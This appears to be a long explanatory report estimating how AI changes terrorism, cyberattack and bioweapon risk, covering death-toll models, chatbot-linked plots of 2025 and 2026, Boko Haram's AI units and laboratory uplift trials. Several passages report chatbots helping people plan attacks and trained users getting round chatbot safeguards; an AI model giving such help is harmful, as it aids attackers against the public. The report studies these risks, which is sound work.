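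The paper also points out that California's law on advanced AI covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the companies' biological thresholds are mostly about far larger disasters. On the original curve, about 2.6 terrorist attacks a year kill at least 50 people, so decades of data are relevant to the legal threshold, but almost none are relevant to a threshold for an attack that kills millions.

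### Cyber models, where harm is money

Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to put numbers on all three factors, with money in place of deaths. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from a worldwide cost of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides that cost among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much AI would add for each. For stolen passwords, the calculation is

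80 million attempts × 20% more attempts × 12% success × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year, assuming the public can use an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Attackers | Cost without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled and ordinary criminals | $260 billion | $49.65 billion | 19% |
| Skilled extortion groups | $150 billion | $18 billion | 12% |
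| Elite and state-level attackers | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.3% |

Most of the increase comes from numerous small attacks, and the number of attacks that cost at least $3 billion rises by only about 0.04%. This result follows largely from the model's assumptions that the cost of each successful attack is fixed, so AI cannot make attacks more severe, and that the AI gives little help to state-level attackers.

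The total also depends little on what the AI can do. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs, so the estimate assumes a 60% success rate for skilled groups. If the AI had never completed it, the estimated increase would still be $49.9 billion, because the figures for low-skilled attackers are not based on that test.

The baseline also has an implausible tail. It implies 1.2 successful national-scale attacks a year, each costing $10 billion. But NotPetya, a 2017 attack that cost about that much, was plausibly one of the two most damaging cyberattacks ever, according to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). The researchers who made the $67.9 billion estimate acknowledge that they chose the baseline figures to add up to $500 billion.

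Halstead and Righetti focus on the most expensive attacks. They model self-spreading programs, called worms, that destroy or lock data. The hardest part of making such a worm is finding a way to break into widely used software without any action by the victim. In April 2017, someone leaked US National Security Agency tools for doing this, and within two months attackers had used them in two huge worm attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya.

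That leak is a rough natural experiment on what happens when the hardest step disappears. The model uses a similar scenario, in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such a tool in three months. Under this scenario, the median survey estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The two increases are similar in size, as they would be if attacks became more frequent but not much more costly.

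Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch a worm. The survey also took place before Claude Mythos became much better at exploiting software flaws. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

Murray and colleagues let AI change every factor in their nine cyber models, including damage per attack. They distinguish three effects: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and access to bigger or better-defended targets. Access to bigger targets most resembles a rise in severity or in the maximum severity.

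The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. For a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the human experts' estimates of total risk were so skewed that the mean was above the 75th percentile. Language models acting as experts gave lower estimates with a lighter tail.

This heavy tail describes uncertainty about the yearly cost, not how the cost varies from one attack to the next. For quantities, the method uses distributions with a fixed maximum, so it gives no weight to damage beyond the limit fitted to each expert's answers. It could therefore underestimate rare, extreme attacks even if the experts' typical figures were right.

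### Attackers drawn to easier attacks

AI might mainly help people carry out simple attacks that kill few people, the kind most terrorists already prefer. Righetti notes that even al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for September 11 because of its scale and complexity.

Suppose AI doubles the number of severe attacks from 25 to 50 a year, but the additional attacks have an exponent of 3.3, like American mass public shootings. Attacks with at least 100 deaths would become 13% more common, and attacks as large as September 11 only 0.6% more common. Severe attacks would kill about 440 more people a year, nearly all of them in smaller incidents.

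This change could also mislead forecasters, because the additional small attacks would make the tail look lighter than it is. A single power law fitted to all 50 attacks would have an exponent of about 2.74 and would predict an attack the size of September 11 every 350 years, when the true rate would still be about one every 103 years.

Easier options could reduce the worst risks if they diverted attackers from more ambitious plans. But Righetti also gives reasons some attackers might prefer a difficult and unprecedented weapon, such as its power to shock and attract media coverage. News of a dangerous new virus might inspire several attempts at once.

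### AI-aided defence

The same AI systems can help defenders find software flaws, spot plots or respond to outbreaks. The historical distribution of death tolls already reflects past prevention, so AI's effect on it depends on whether defence improves faster than attack.

If AI doubles the number of attacks that would succeed, new defences have to stop half of them to restore the original rate. Measures that save lives after an attack can reduce the frequency of very deadly attacks by more than they reduce the average death toll. Cutting every death toll by 20% would make attacks above any given size 27% rarer, again because of the exponent of 1.4. In the planning-time model, police could cancel out the 17% faster growth in potential death tolls by detecting plots 17% faster.

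Offsetting the new attack mode would be much harder. In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, so defences would have to prevent about 86% of epidemics. They could do this by reducing the share of releases that cause an epidemic from 20% to about 3%. The experts disagreed about how feasible containment is. Some cited Ebola outbreaks, which governments had kept from spreading worldwide, and others cited the failure to contain COVID-19.

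Defence may also work best against the attacks that contribute least to the tail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that defensive AI is most mature against ordinary cybercrime, but gives no data for this judgement. If defence removed 75% of the extra harm that AI enables low-skilled and ordinary criminals to cause, the total extra harm from AI would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Skilled groups and state-level attackers would then cause 60% of that total, up from 27%.

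The history of computer worms is some evidence that defence works. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected up to tens of millions of computers. Better security made this much harder, and states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. If AI makes the hardest step easy again, individuals could once more carry out attacks on this scale.

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about preventing that by keeping AI systems behind company safeguards or by giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondents thought each measure would reduce the risk compared with releasing an unprotected system that anyone could download. But they expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

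Better defence against ordinary attacks could hide a growing risk of extreme ones. Suppose AI helps police stop a fifth of severe attacks while raising the chance of an epidemic to 1.05% a year. Over a decade there would be about 50 fewer severe attacks, and roughly 1,750 fewer people would die in them. There would be a 90% chance of no epidemic in that time, in which case terrorism would appear from the data to be getting less deadly. Yet by Righetti's published figures, expected deaths from epidemics over the decade would have risen by 120,000.

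## Plots of 2025 and 2026 in which attackers used chatbots

Some of the people who planned shootings, stabbings and bombings in 2025 and 2026 used chatbots to prepare. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, collects such cases. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which attackers used chatbots. The researchers looked for cases in which people used AI to help prepare or carry out an attack, and excluded the many extremists who use it only for propaganda. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it, but have released few details.

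Militant Wire, a publication on extremism, keeps a separate database of plots from 2025. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), the plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and security, picture the planned attack, and refine their tactics by conversing with it.

### Six attacks

The table lists six attacks that investigators, prosecutors or victims' families have linked to chatbots.

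| Attack | Method | Reported use of a chatbot | Deaths, excluding the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle explosion | Questions about explosives and the police | 0 |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Shooting | Alleged discussion of plans | 2 |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Car bomb | Research on explosives | 0 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Stabbing | Manifesto and plan | 0 |
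| Red Fort, New Delhi, November 2025 | Car bomb | Alleged research on rockets and explosives | 11 |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Shooting | Alleged in a lawsuit | 8 |

The man behind the Las Vegas explosion asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He shot himself just before his vehicle exploded outside a hotel, and seven other people had minor injuries. He was serving in the US Army's special forces, so he probably knew more about weapons than most attackers do. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him only public information. Earlier the same day, a man in New Orleans killed 14 people by driving a pickup truck into a crowd. He had used smart glasses for reconnaissance, as Broekaret and Clarke note in an essay for the Hudson Institute, but driving into a crowd required no technical advice.

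In Palm Springs, a 25-year-old man died when he blew up his car outside a fertility clinic. According to a federal criminal complaint, records from an AI chat program show that he used it to research explosives. The complaint also accuses an acquaintance of shipping him materials and staying with him for about two weeks that winter. The acquaintance died in custody before trial, so no court tested the accusation. If it is true, the bomber had help that a chatbot could not have given him. The explosion was one of the largest that the FBI had investigated in Southern California. Nobody else died, partly because the clinic had no patients in it, so the timing affected the death toll more than any improvement that AI made to the bomb.

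The Red Fort attack was the deadliest of the six. The bomber killed himself and 11 others and injured 29, according to The Week (2026), though some counts put the death toll at 15. India's National Investigation Agency charged ten people in May 2026. The agency alleges that the group's bomb-maker learned about explosive devices and rockets from YouTube and ChatGPT, and calls this the "democratisation of terror technology" (The Week, *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?*, 2026).

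It is unclear how much those answers contributed to the bomb. The alleged search that The Northlines quotes was about rockets, which the group tested in a forest but did not use in the attack. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of the internet, found that the group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. This finding does not establish that the research made the bomb more powerful.

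The group also had other ways to learn. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* reports that three doctors employed at one university were allegedly involved, and IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case* describes repeated experiments with explosives. The bomber began reviving the group in early 2022, months before the public release of ChatGPT. The group could probably have built a car bomb without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

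The attack's death toll was not unusual either. Bombings in Delhi killed 62 people in 2005, at least 20 in September 2008 and 15 in 2011. With an exponent of 2.4, about 77% of attacks that kill at least 10 people kill at least 12. The attack might have been deadlier if police had not disrupted the group. According to the chargesheet, the bomber had not fixed a date and panicked after several arrests. Police had also just seized about 2,900 kg of explosives in a connected investigation.

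The other three attackers used guns or knives, which require much less technical knowledge. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. That death toll is close to the average of 7.1 in Fox's database of American mass public shootings. The Florida State University shooting killed too few people to qualify for that database. According to a House Homeland Security Committee page, the suspect allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT.

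In Pirkkala, a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three girls at school, all of whom survived. If AI made a difference in these three cases, it probably did so by encouraging the attacker or improving the plan.

Six attacks are far too few to show a change in the distribution of death tolls. Three of them killed someone other than the attacker, and one of those three killed at least 10 people. In Clauset and Woodard's data, 8.3% of deadly attacks killed at least 10 people. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three deadly attacks would be that severe is 23%, so one such attack is not surprising.

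If AI doubled every death toll, attacks that would have killed five people would kill ten, and the share with at least ten deaths would rise to roughly 20%. Reliably detecting that rise would take about 60 deadly attacks, chosen without regard to death toll. The six in the table were not chosen that way, because deadlier attacks get more attention.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed account of how an organisation uses AI is *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in Nigeria that has split into rival factions.

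HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions had set up specialist units to put questions to AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign jihadists trained selected members, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The units asked for help identifying captured weapons, fixing faults, designing explosives, and planning and reviewing attacks. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users got round some of the safeguards.

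The former members described several benefits, which would affect the risk in different ways:

- **More powerful explosives.** These could raise the number of deaths per attack.
- **Fewer mistakes.** "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If so, fewer attacks would fail during preparation.
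- **Smaller units.** One man recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said that AI had taught them that 20 were sometimes enough. This would save the group's own fighters and might let it attack more often, but it does not imply more victims per attack.

The study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and it does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The Global Terrorism Index, an annual ranking of countries by the impact of terrorism, attributed more than 6,600 deaths to Boko Haram in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared. The editor's introduction to Juelich's article says that AI has made the group deadlier, but the interviews alone cannot establish this. Researchers would have to compare the group's attacks before and after it adopted AI, and account for changes in its weapons, in the army's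 operations and in the fighting between factions.

The interviews have other limits. All 27 interviewees had left the group and were describing its use of AI from memory. Because ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, some of the accounts may be second-hand. The interviews also describe older AI systems, and newer ones may be more useful.

Some former members were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, although the group had used AI only for conventional attacks. That openness matters more for the tail of the distribution than better bombs do. An organisation like this has money and staff that a lone attacker lacks, though money and staff were not enough for Aum Shinrikyo.

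### More attempts, fewer failures or higher tolls

If AI led more people to attempt attacks, the number of plots, including failed ones, would rise. If it made attackers less likely to fail, a larger share of plots would end in an attack. If it made attacks deadlier, the number of deaths per attack would rise, even if the number of plots stayed the same.

The known cases are too few to have changed the number of plots much. ICCT's eleven plots in 22 months amount to six a year across two continents. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union alone in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of them failed or were foiled, and that they killed six people in total. Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence, so ICCT's count may include a school stabbing that Europol's omits.

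AI could plausibly increase the number of attempts. In the 2010s, Islamic State planners coached recruits in other countries through messaging apps, and a chatbot could now do some of that work for someone with no contacts. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a news article, describes Telegram channels where extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. But the people in these channels were already extremists, and none of the six attacks provides clear evidence that the attacker would have done nothing without a chatbot.

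According to 1490 WMRN's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office found in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all helped its investigators plan attacks, though Google and OpenAI said the tests involved earlier models. ICCT reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and judged that a third gave answers that would help terrorists. An attacker still has to carry out the plan, and neither result measures how much more often people with such help would succeed.

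The evidence that AI reduces failures comes mainly from the Boko Haram interviews. Lone attackers have more to gain from advice because they have no experienced colleagues to ask. However, the two lone bombers in the table killed only themselves. Attacks without AI also commonly kill no one else. Righetti found that only about 11% of terrorist attacks in the United States cause a death.

There is even less evidence that chatbots raised death tolls. None of the six attacks was unusually deadly for its method, and the claim about Boko Haram's explosives rests on former members' memories. This does not rule out a large effect on the worst attacks. If AI made attacks with 1,000 deaths ten times as frequent, the yearly chance of one on Clauset and Woodard's curve would rise from about 4% to about 33%. There would still be a 45% chance of two years passing without one.

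In March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how AI had changed extremists' ability to carry out attacks. The committee wrote in its letter that the threats were not well understood.

### Why the known cases can mislead

ICCT's collection contains only plots that involved AI, so it has no comparison group. Even if half of the twelve plots had ended in an attack, that would reveal little without the rate for similar plots that did not involve AI. A better study would start with every known plot in a country and check each for chatbot use.

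That comparison would also be flawed, because people who use chatbots differ from those who do not. About a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18. If teenagers use chatbots more than older suspects do and are less capable attackers, plots involving AI would tend to fail more often, even if the AI helped the attackers.

Some overlap between attackers and AI users is also inevitable. If half of the people behind the EU's 45 attacks had used a chatbot for any purpose, about 22 of the attacks would involve a chatbot user even if AI had no effect. ICCT's focus on planning excludes some of these cases, but not those in which an attacker asked a chatbot something that a search engine would have answered just as well.

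Investigators usually find chat logs after they arrest someone or recover a dead attacker's devices, so the record rarely includes people who consult a chatbot and then give up, or attackers who delete their logs or escape. ChatGPT is the named chatbot in five of the six attacks above, probably because it is popular and because police can ask the company that runs it for records. A model that runs on the attacker's own computer leaves no such records with a company.

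Publicity is another source of bias, because a chatbot makes a case more newsworthy. Prosecutors may emphasise the chatbot's role to show that an attacker planned ahead, and families suing an AI company have a reason to argue that its product contributed to the attack. Companies have a reason to play down their products' role, as when OpenAI described the Las Vegas answers as public information. Much of the available information about Red Fort, Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge consists of allegations.

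Chat logs can also help police stop attacks, which makes the effect of AI harder to see. Suppose there are 100 plots a year without AI and police stop 40 of them, leaving 60 attacks. AI then raises the number of plots to 150, but the logs help police stop 90, which again leaves 60 attacks. The 50% rise in plots would, on its own, suggest that AI had made terrorism worse. The failure rate would also rise from 40% to 60%, which could be mistaken for a sign that AI had made attackers less competent.

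Chat logs can help prevent an attack only if someone acts on them in time. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but did not alert the police until after the shooting, eight months later. Investigators in Las Vegas and Palm Springs also learned of the attackers' chatbot use only after the explosions.

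## Experiments on whether AI helps novices in biology

The known plots have no comparison group, so we can't tell from them how much the chatbots helped. Uplift trials include a comparison group, and several have tested novices in biology. Novices' success rate is an important input to Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American non-profit research organisation, ran a trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when the paper came out. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors.

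The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

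Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers gave them goals but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks used low-risk materials and represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rate for each task.

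| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

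### Does the result rule out a ten-point gain?

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, the true effect could be quite different. A 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.0% to 12.6% with AI, and from 2.8% to 14.5% without. Newcombe's method, a standard way to combine two such intervals, puts the upper limit for the gain from AI at

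−1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9 percentage points

The lower limit is −9.9 points. The interval therefore excludes a gain of ten percentage points, the size that Righetti's laboratory threshold requires.

It does so by a small margin. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the upper limit would have been 10.2 points. The trial also differed from the one in Righetti's threshold, which would give science graduates three months to produce a complete virus. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, did the core tasks as separate exercises, and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

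Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it at 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of finishing.

The trial had little power to detect such an effect, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate seen in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

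### Faster progress, but not more completions

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, though the AI group's lead in that task was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the one between the full groups, because AI might have affected who kept attending. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed for the other tasks or for the core sequence as a whole.

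The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). A lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones, so these 21 results are not independent evidence. In DNA assembly, the AI group led at every step except the last.

The results for single tasks show why the AI group's lead did not result in more people completing both tasks. About 14 people with AI produced the virus, and about nine did so without it. But only four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with five of the nine. AI may have helped some weaker participants through one hard task without enabling them to complete both. With numbers this small, chance could also explain the pattern.

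The DNA task depended on exact sequences and the right choice of materials, and the chatbots often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the internet group's.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so data from each task help to estimate the effects on the others, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

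The figure of 1.42 applies to one task. For all three tasks in the core sequence, the model estimates that AI makes completion 1.32 times as likely. If the tasks were independent, the gains would multiply to 2.9 times, but people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next.

An effect of this size would change Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic only slightly, because science graduates account for about 20% of baseline attacks in that model. If AI made their laboratory success 1.42 times as likely and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would rise by about 8%. At 2.62 times, the top of the interval, it would rise by about 32%. By comparison, AI that passes both of Righetti's thresholds raises the chance sevenfold in the model.

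### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the completion rates. Most overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
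| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated what beginners can do. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, close to the estimate from the Bayesian model, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Neither comparison is very reliable because there were only 17 virologists.

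The results changed forecasters' opinions about novices more than their opinions about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps partly because the forecasters had by then seen one another's predictions.

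The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have improved faster than most forecasters expected.

The forecasters also expected outbreak risk to rise more slowly than novices' laboratory skill. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.3% if half of a trial's participants completed the core tasks, about four times their estimate if 5% did.

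### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory trial gave a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Over three days, each participant tried to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein.

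Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who had no AI. Even if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the internet group but describes only two successes, one at each attempt.

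Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial does not show what novices could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well and described the study as a test of method.

The observations are more useful than the success rates. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but users said its long answers slowed them down.

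### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI in a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

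With AI, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be a ratio of odds, not of success rates.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
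| DNA programming task | 17% | 78% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | – |

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four task sets, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. The experts could not use AI or consult colleagues, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison does not show that AI made novices as capable as experts.

On most task sets, the best AI model alone did better than novices who used AI. In a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some participants evidently failed to get the best answers from the models, or got good answers but didn't trust them.

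Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which AI did not help. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that the task was based on, so nobody had to search for the main source. This suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other task sets came from finding information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to answer, so the result may have other causes.

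About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, though this does not show that every safeguard failed.

### Written attack plans

Trials of written plans have produced mixed results. In a 2024 RAND trial, 36 people with varying levels of experience planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The plans were about equally viable with and without AI, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, so the trial may have underestimated how much a model without safeguards could help.

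In OpenAI's trial of the same year, whose scores Walsh used, average accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, though the effect was not significant. That would fit the review's suggestion that people with some biological training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Anthropic's trials in 2025 found larger gains. Novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic's result helped persuade the company to release the model with stricter protections. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to need those protections.

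A plan with a higher score may still fail. In a trial of an earlier model that year, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### Why laboratory gains are smaller

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study and in Active Site's used broadly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The choice of AI is therefore not the main reason the computer and laboratory results differ.

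A better explanation is that written tasks partly measure the AI's ability. A participant can copy a correct answer without understanding it or being able to carry it out in a laboratory. The virology test that Zhang and colleagues used covers practical laboratory problems, and the leading model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter.

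Physical skills are also hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. On YouTube, they could watch someone handle cells and see what healthy ones look like. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than lighter users.

But poor physical skill alone cannot explain the small gain in the laboratory. Suppose a task requires finding the right method and then carrying it out. If AI triples the chance of finding the method and the two steps are independent, it triples the chance of completing the task, however difficult the physical work is. So either AI helped people find the method less than computer tests suggest, or the people who found it only because of AI were more likely than the others to fail at carrying it out.

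There is some evidence for both. The internet group had eight weeks to find methods, which gave it time to catch up. The AI group's lead in the early steps mostly did not result in more finished work, as one would expect if AI helped less able people reach the later stages.

Written plans earn partial credit, so a plan can score well despite a single mistake that would make the experiment fail. *RSP Evaluations* summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In a trial of written virology protocols, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the group without AI to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The protocols that people wrote with Mythos Preview's help still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an older model.

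The possible gain from AI also depends on how often people succeed without it. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have made success more than 1.8 times as likely. In the computer study, overall accuracy without AI was only 5%, which left room for a much larger increase. A high success rate without AI does not explain why the trial's AI group did only a little better at producing a virus and slightly worse at assembling DNA, since few people in either group succeeded at those tasks.

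### Newer models and what developers conclude

The laboratory results are for the AI available in 2025. Written tests have become less informative since then. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Developers have therefore turned to harder tasks and to trials with experts.

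Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had already called the CB-2 decision much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

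The CB-1 judgement and Active Site's result can both be right. Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and someone with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's participants did. A company can also treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help.

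Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its decision.

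Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria, and another was about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

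In the two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Such opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it helped.

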